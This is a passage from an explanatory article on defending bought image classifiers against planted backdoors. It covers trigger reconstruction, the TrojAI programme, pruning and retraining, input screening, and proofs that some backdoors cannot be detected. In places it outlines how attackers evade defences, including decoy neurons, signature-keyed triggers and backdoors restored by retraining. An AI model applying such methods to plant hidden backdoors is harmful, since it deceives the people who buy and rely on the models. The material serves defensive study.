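Suppose the recycling firm runs this search on its ten-label model. For nine of the labels, the smallest patches cover 1,900, 2,100, 2,200, 2,300, 2,500, 2,600, 2,700, 2,900 and 3,100 pixels. For "cardboard", 300 pixels are enough. The median of the ten sizes is 2,400, and the median distance from it is 300. Neural Cleanse scores each label by its distance from the median, scaled so that the score behaves like a number of standard deviations:

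$$\frac{2{,}400-300}{1.4826\times 300}=4.7$$

A label with an unusually small patch and a score above 2 counts as suspicious, so the firm would flag "cardboard". If the attacker had used a large trigger that needed 1,800 pixels, the score would have been 1.3, and the model would have passed.

The results of a 2024 competition suggest which triggers this kind of search can recover. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, and competitors tried to reconstruct the triggers clearly enough for people to recognise them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that came second. Survey participants chose from eight possible answers, and 92% recognised a reconstructed clownfish sticker. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain effect, an average of 12.5% chose correctly, the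 rate expected from guessing.

Natural triggers are hard to find for a different reason. A model with no backdoor may also respond strongly to a small picture of a tennis ball, so finding such a patch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues report that some patches fool honestly trained object detectors more than half the time, while reconstructed triggers in backdoored detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time. Neural Cleanse also missed most of the worn triggers that Wenger and colleagues tested.

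The search can also take a long time because it has to cover every label. Searching an object detector takes even longer, since the patch could affect many boxes in each picture. Older methods, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per detector, but a newer one that drops unpromising boxes early took a few hundred seconds. An open-set face model comes without a list of labels to search, so the buyer would have to look for a patch that makes different people match one another.

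Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way for attackers to plant backdoors that defeat this kind of reconstruction without becoming less effective.

### Searching for something a person could wear

A reconstructed patch often looks like coloured noise, so a guard can't use it to know what to watch for. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a program that reconstructs a rough patch, then compares it with a catalogue of hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. The program pastes each object where it best fits the patch and counts how often the model gives the target label. The paper is dated 2025, but a conference accepted it in 2021.

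The researchers planted 50 backdoors in closed-set face models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The catalogue held objects similar to these accessories, but not the accessories themselves. The table compares their method with brute force, which pastes every object in many places and at many sizes. A search succeeded if its top five included an object of the right kind and colour.

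| Test | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| One accessory, catalogue of 50 | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, 101 unrelated objects added | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

The method was better at finding a working trigger than at finding the original one. In 92% of cases in the first test, it found an object that fooled the model more than 80% of the time. A guard could use such an object to confirm that something is wrong, but might still let in a person wearing the real trigger.

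These tests assumed that the buyer already knew the target label. In a separate test without that knowledge, Raj and colleagues ran the search for every person the model could identify, on ten backdoored networks and ten clean ones. They report that the search flagged 94% of the backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. They argue that the false alarms come from accidental backdoors. That may be true, but a buyer who rejected every flagged model would still reject half of the clean ones.

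### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Competing teams built detectors, and NIST and other evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen, some with backdoors and some without. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

The teams settled on two approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful, especially as models grew larger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and needs no images, but it works best when the model is small and the buyer has a collection of known models to compare it with.

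The programme scored detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best reconstruction methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, and 0.86 in a 2022 round. They scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object-detection models.

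These are good results, but a buyer needs to know what a warning means. An AUC of 0.91 is roughly what a detector would score if it caught 83% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones. If one model in 100 on the market had a backdoor, the share of flagged models that really had one would be

$$\frac{0.83\times 0.01}{0.83\times 0.01+0.17\times 0.99}\approx 5\%$$

A warning would justify a closer look, but not an accusation against the supplier.

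The scores may also be too optimistic for models from an unknown source. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round, and that changing training settings such as the learning rate could greatly affect the detectors' performance. Adapting a method from images to text took teams significant work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, so a buyer would do well to use more than one method.

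Clean models with natural weaknesses caused many of the false alarms. One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, tries to identify them by comparing the features in a reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If a patch that makes the model classify cats as dogs mostly adds dog-like features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

### Pruning and retraining

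A buyer can also try to repair the model without finding out whether it has a backdoor. Gu and colleagues had noticed that some neurons in their backdoored sign detector responded only to the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this. They ran clean images through a model, ranked the neurons in one of its last layers by how active they were, and removed the least active first. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by more than 4%.

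The first neurons pruned contributed to neither the model's normal task nor the backdoor. The next ones served only the backdoor, so removing them weakened the attack without much loss of accuracy. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recognition model triggered by sunglasses, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note.

A dishonest trainer who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues removed the idle neurons, trained the backdoor into the rest, and then put the idle ones back as decoys. A buyer who prunes this model removes the decoys first. By the time pruning had disabled the backdoor in the face model, accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 23%.

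Retraining on clean images has the opposite weakness, because it hardly changes neurons that respond only to the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore combined it with pruning. Pruning removes the neurons that respond only to the trigger, and retraining alters any backdoor neurons that are also active on clean images. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | Attack | Untreated | Retrained | Pruned and retrained |
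|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Designed to survive pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Designed to survive pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combined method didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images in any of these tests, and the retraining took only minutes. For faces, retraining alone worked just as well. For traffic signs, pruning made a large difference against the ordinary attack. A trainer would choose that attack if they expected the buyer only to retrain.

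The sign detector was still not safe. The attacker in that test wanted any wrong answer, so the success rate is the share of the detector's accuracy that the trigger destroys. After the repair, the detector was right about 87% of ordinary signs but only

$$(1-0.288)\times 87.3\% = 62\%$$

of signs with the sticky note. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary ones that any sticker would cause, but the paper doesn't give the honest detector's accuracy on the same signs.

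Truong and colleagues tested retraining on more networks in 2020. They trained models on poisoned data, then retrained each one on a smaller clean set, about 650 images for the flower photographs and 7,600 for CIFAR-10. The table shows average attack success rates before and after retraining, with a black square as the trigger.

| Network | Flowers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75% → 8% | 74% → 4% |
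| NasNet | 65% → 18% | 74% → 9% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33% → 5% | 67% → 5% |

Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Most of the remaining attack success rates are low enough to be ordinary confusion between classes, but NasNet's 18% is probably too high for that. Retraining sometimes failed against strong patterns that covered the whole image. Those patterns were easy to see, so a person checking the images would be more likely to stop them than retraining would.

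### Whether a repair lasts

Liu et al. and Truong et al. mostly tested attackers who had not prepared for retraining. In a later attack by Jin et al., retraining on clean data restores a hidden backdoor instead of removing it. A buyer who tests a model on delivery should therefore test it again after any retraining, although a clean result is only reassuring if the test can detect that kind of trigger.

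Repairing a model just in case it has a backdoor can also make it less accurate. In a 2024 TrojAI round, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after simple pruning. Accuracy on ordinary images after pruning was 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. Fine-Pruning undoes some of this damage by retraining the model afterwards, which requires enough clean, labelled images to restore the lost accuracy.

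One of the TrojAI teams developed SEAM, a repair method in which the buyer retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ordinary skill and the backdoor, then teaches it the correct labels again. The second step is meant to restore only the ordinary skill, because the clean images contain nothing to restore the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call the method promising but conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that no current repair can guarantee a clean model.

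### Checking images in service

A buyer can also check incoming images for triggers without modifying the model. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, blends each new image with several clean ones and compares the model's predictions. A model without a backdoor gives uncertain predictions for a blend of a bottle and a battery. But if the bottle image contains a working trigger, the model keeps predicting the target label whatever the other image shows.

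The uncertainty of an answer is its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. Suppose the recycling firm's model gives four classes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on a typical blend without the sticker. The entropy is 1.8 bits. With the sticker, it gives "cardboard" 97% and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes, for an entropy of 0.3 bits. The firm would reject any image whose average entropy across the blends was unusually low.

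STRIP requires no knowledge of the trigger or access to the model's parameters, but it relies on the trigger surviving the blending. A faint pattern may not survive, and an attacker can train a backdoor to work only when the rest of the picture is intact. The method also multiplies the computation required. A car that processed 20 pictures a second and blended each with 50 others would have to run its model 1,000 extra times a second.

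Some TrojAI teams tried blurring incoming images to remove fine patterns. Blurring takes little computation, but Wenger and colleagues had already found that sunglasses and bandanas still activated a backdoor in blurred photos.

Another TrojAI method corrects the model's answer instead of rejecting the image. It compares the model's internal activity on the new image with its activity on 300 clean ones, then uses a separate network to adjust the activity on the new image. In the 2024 round, this cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more, far better than pruning. However, the team trained the separate network using 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few buyers have such a collection. In a further test, using clean images from the wrong subject raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

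### Asking other models to look at the picture

In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used five commercial vision-language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, to check each image for signs of tampering. The system treated an image as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

The researchers tested 100 images from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of ordinary objects. The vote caught all 37 poisoned images and wrongly flagged eight of the 263 clean ones. Individual models were much less reliable. One flagged 39% of the clean photos in one face dataset, and another missed every poisoned image of an ordinary object. Because the test included only 37 poisoned images, the vote's true miss rate could still be about 8%.

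The test also favored the inspecting models, because the triggers had been added by computer and the models were instructed to look for make-up, stickers, noise and accessories that seemed digitally inserted. Real sunglasses worn in front of a camera leave no trace of editing. A system that flagged all sunglasses would catch the attacker, but also many honest visitors. The method therefore seems better suited to screening uploaded photos than to checking people at a door.

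Wahida and colleagues also tried to neutralise the triggers. Their program changed each flagged image step by step until a classifier gave the right answer, and it succeeded every time. But the program needed the right answer in advance. A training photo's label might supply it, whereas a system identifying people at a door would not have it. The classifier in the test had also been trained only on clean data, and a buyer who had such a classifier could use it instead of the suspect model.

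The perfect success rate also does not show that the program removed the triggers. The program could change any pixel in the face photos by more than half of the full brightness range, and adversarial examples fool ordinary classifiers with much smaller changes.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The methods described so far fail against particular attacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test can catch every backdoor if the attacker controls the training and standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

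The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers buyers who can only feed inputs to a model and see its answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a step to any clean classifier that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the backdoor is too, however many ordinary images the buyer tries.

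A buyer who can open the model might notice the added step. A stronger result covers buyers who see everything, including the parameters and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. These models pass the input through a layer of random numbers and learn only how to combine the results. The attacker uses the agreed data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers still look random to anyone without the attacker's secret. For one type of model, distinguishing them from untampered numbers would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

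The proof doesn't cover the deep networks in most vision systems, which learn all their layers, but that doesn't mean those networks are safe. The signature trigger would work better in an uploaded file than through a camera, because a signature depends on exact values and ordinary changes in light and focus would probably destroy it.

Undetectable doesn't necessarily mean impossible to remove. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer *g*(*x*) is a linear function of the input. Then for any random *r*,

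$$g(x)=g(x+r)-g(r)$$

To get the answer for a suspicious input *x* without giving *x* to the model, the user asks about *x* + *r* and *r*, which both look random and are very unlikely to contain the trigger, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This also works for some more complicated functions, but nobody knows a rule of this kind for deciding whether a photo shows a stop sign.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more reassuring result about outsiders who can only poison data. It applies when the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the program has learned from those examples to tell triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too, so the attacker could not plant a rule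 that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

This doesn't help most buyers directly, because they have no triggered examples to learn from. The proof also doesn't cover specially optimised images, such as those in some clean-label attacks, and Kaneko's experiments used language models. But the result means that a labeller who can only change labels can't plant the kind of cryptographic backdoor that a dishonest trainer can.

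### Which defences are open to whom

The table includes the methods from the previous section for builders who still have the training data.

| What the defender holds | Methods open to them | Where these fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and control of the training | Grouping or scoring images, unlearning suspicious ones, voting among several models | Small amounts of poison, ordinary objects as triggers, lost accuracy from voting |
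| The model's parameters and a collection of known clean and backdoored models | Weight analysis | Large models, or models unlike those in the collection |
| The parameters and a few hundred clean images | Trigger reconstruction, or Raj and colleagues' search for worn objects | Large triggers, false alarms from natural features, open-set face models |
| The parameters and enough clean, labelled images for retraining | Pruning and retraining together (Liu and colleagues), or SEAM | Backdoors designed to survive retraining, and no proof of removal |
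| Live images and the model's answers, but not its parameters | STRIP, blurring, or a vote among vision-language models (Wahida and colleagues) | Triggers that fail when blended, real objects that show no sign of editing, delay |
| Live images, the parameters, clean reference images and a collection of known models | Correcting the model's internal activity | Unfamiliar kinds of model, or reference images of the wrong subject |
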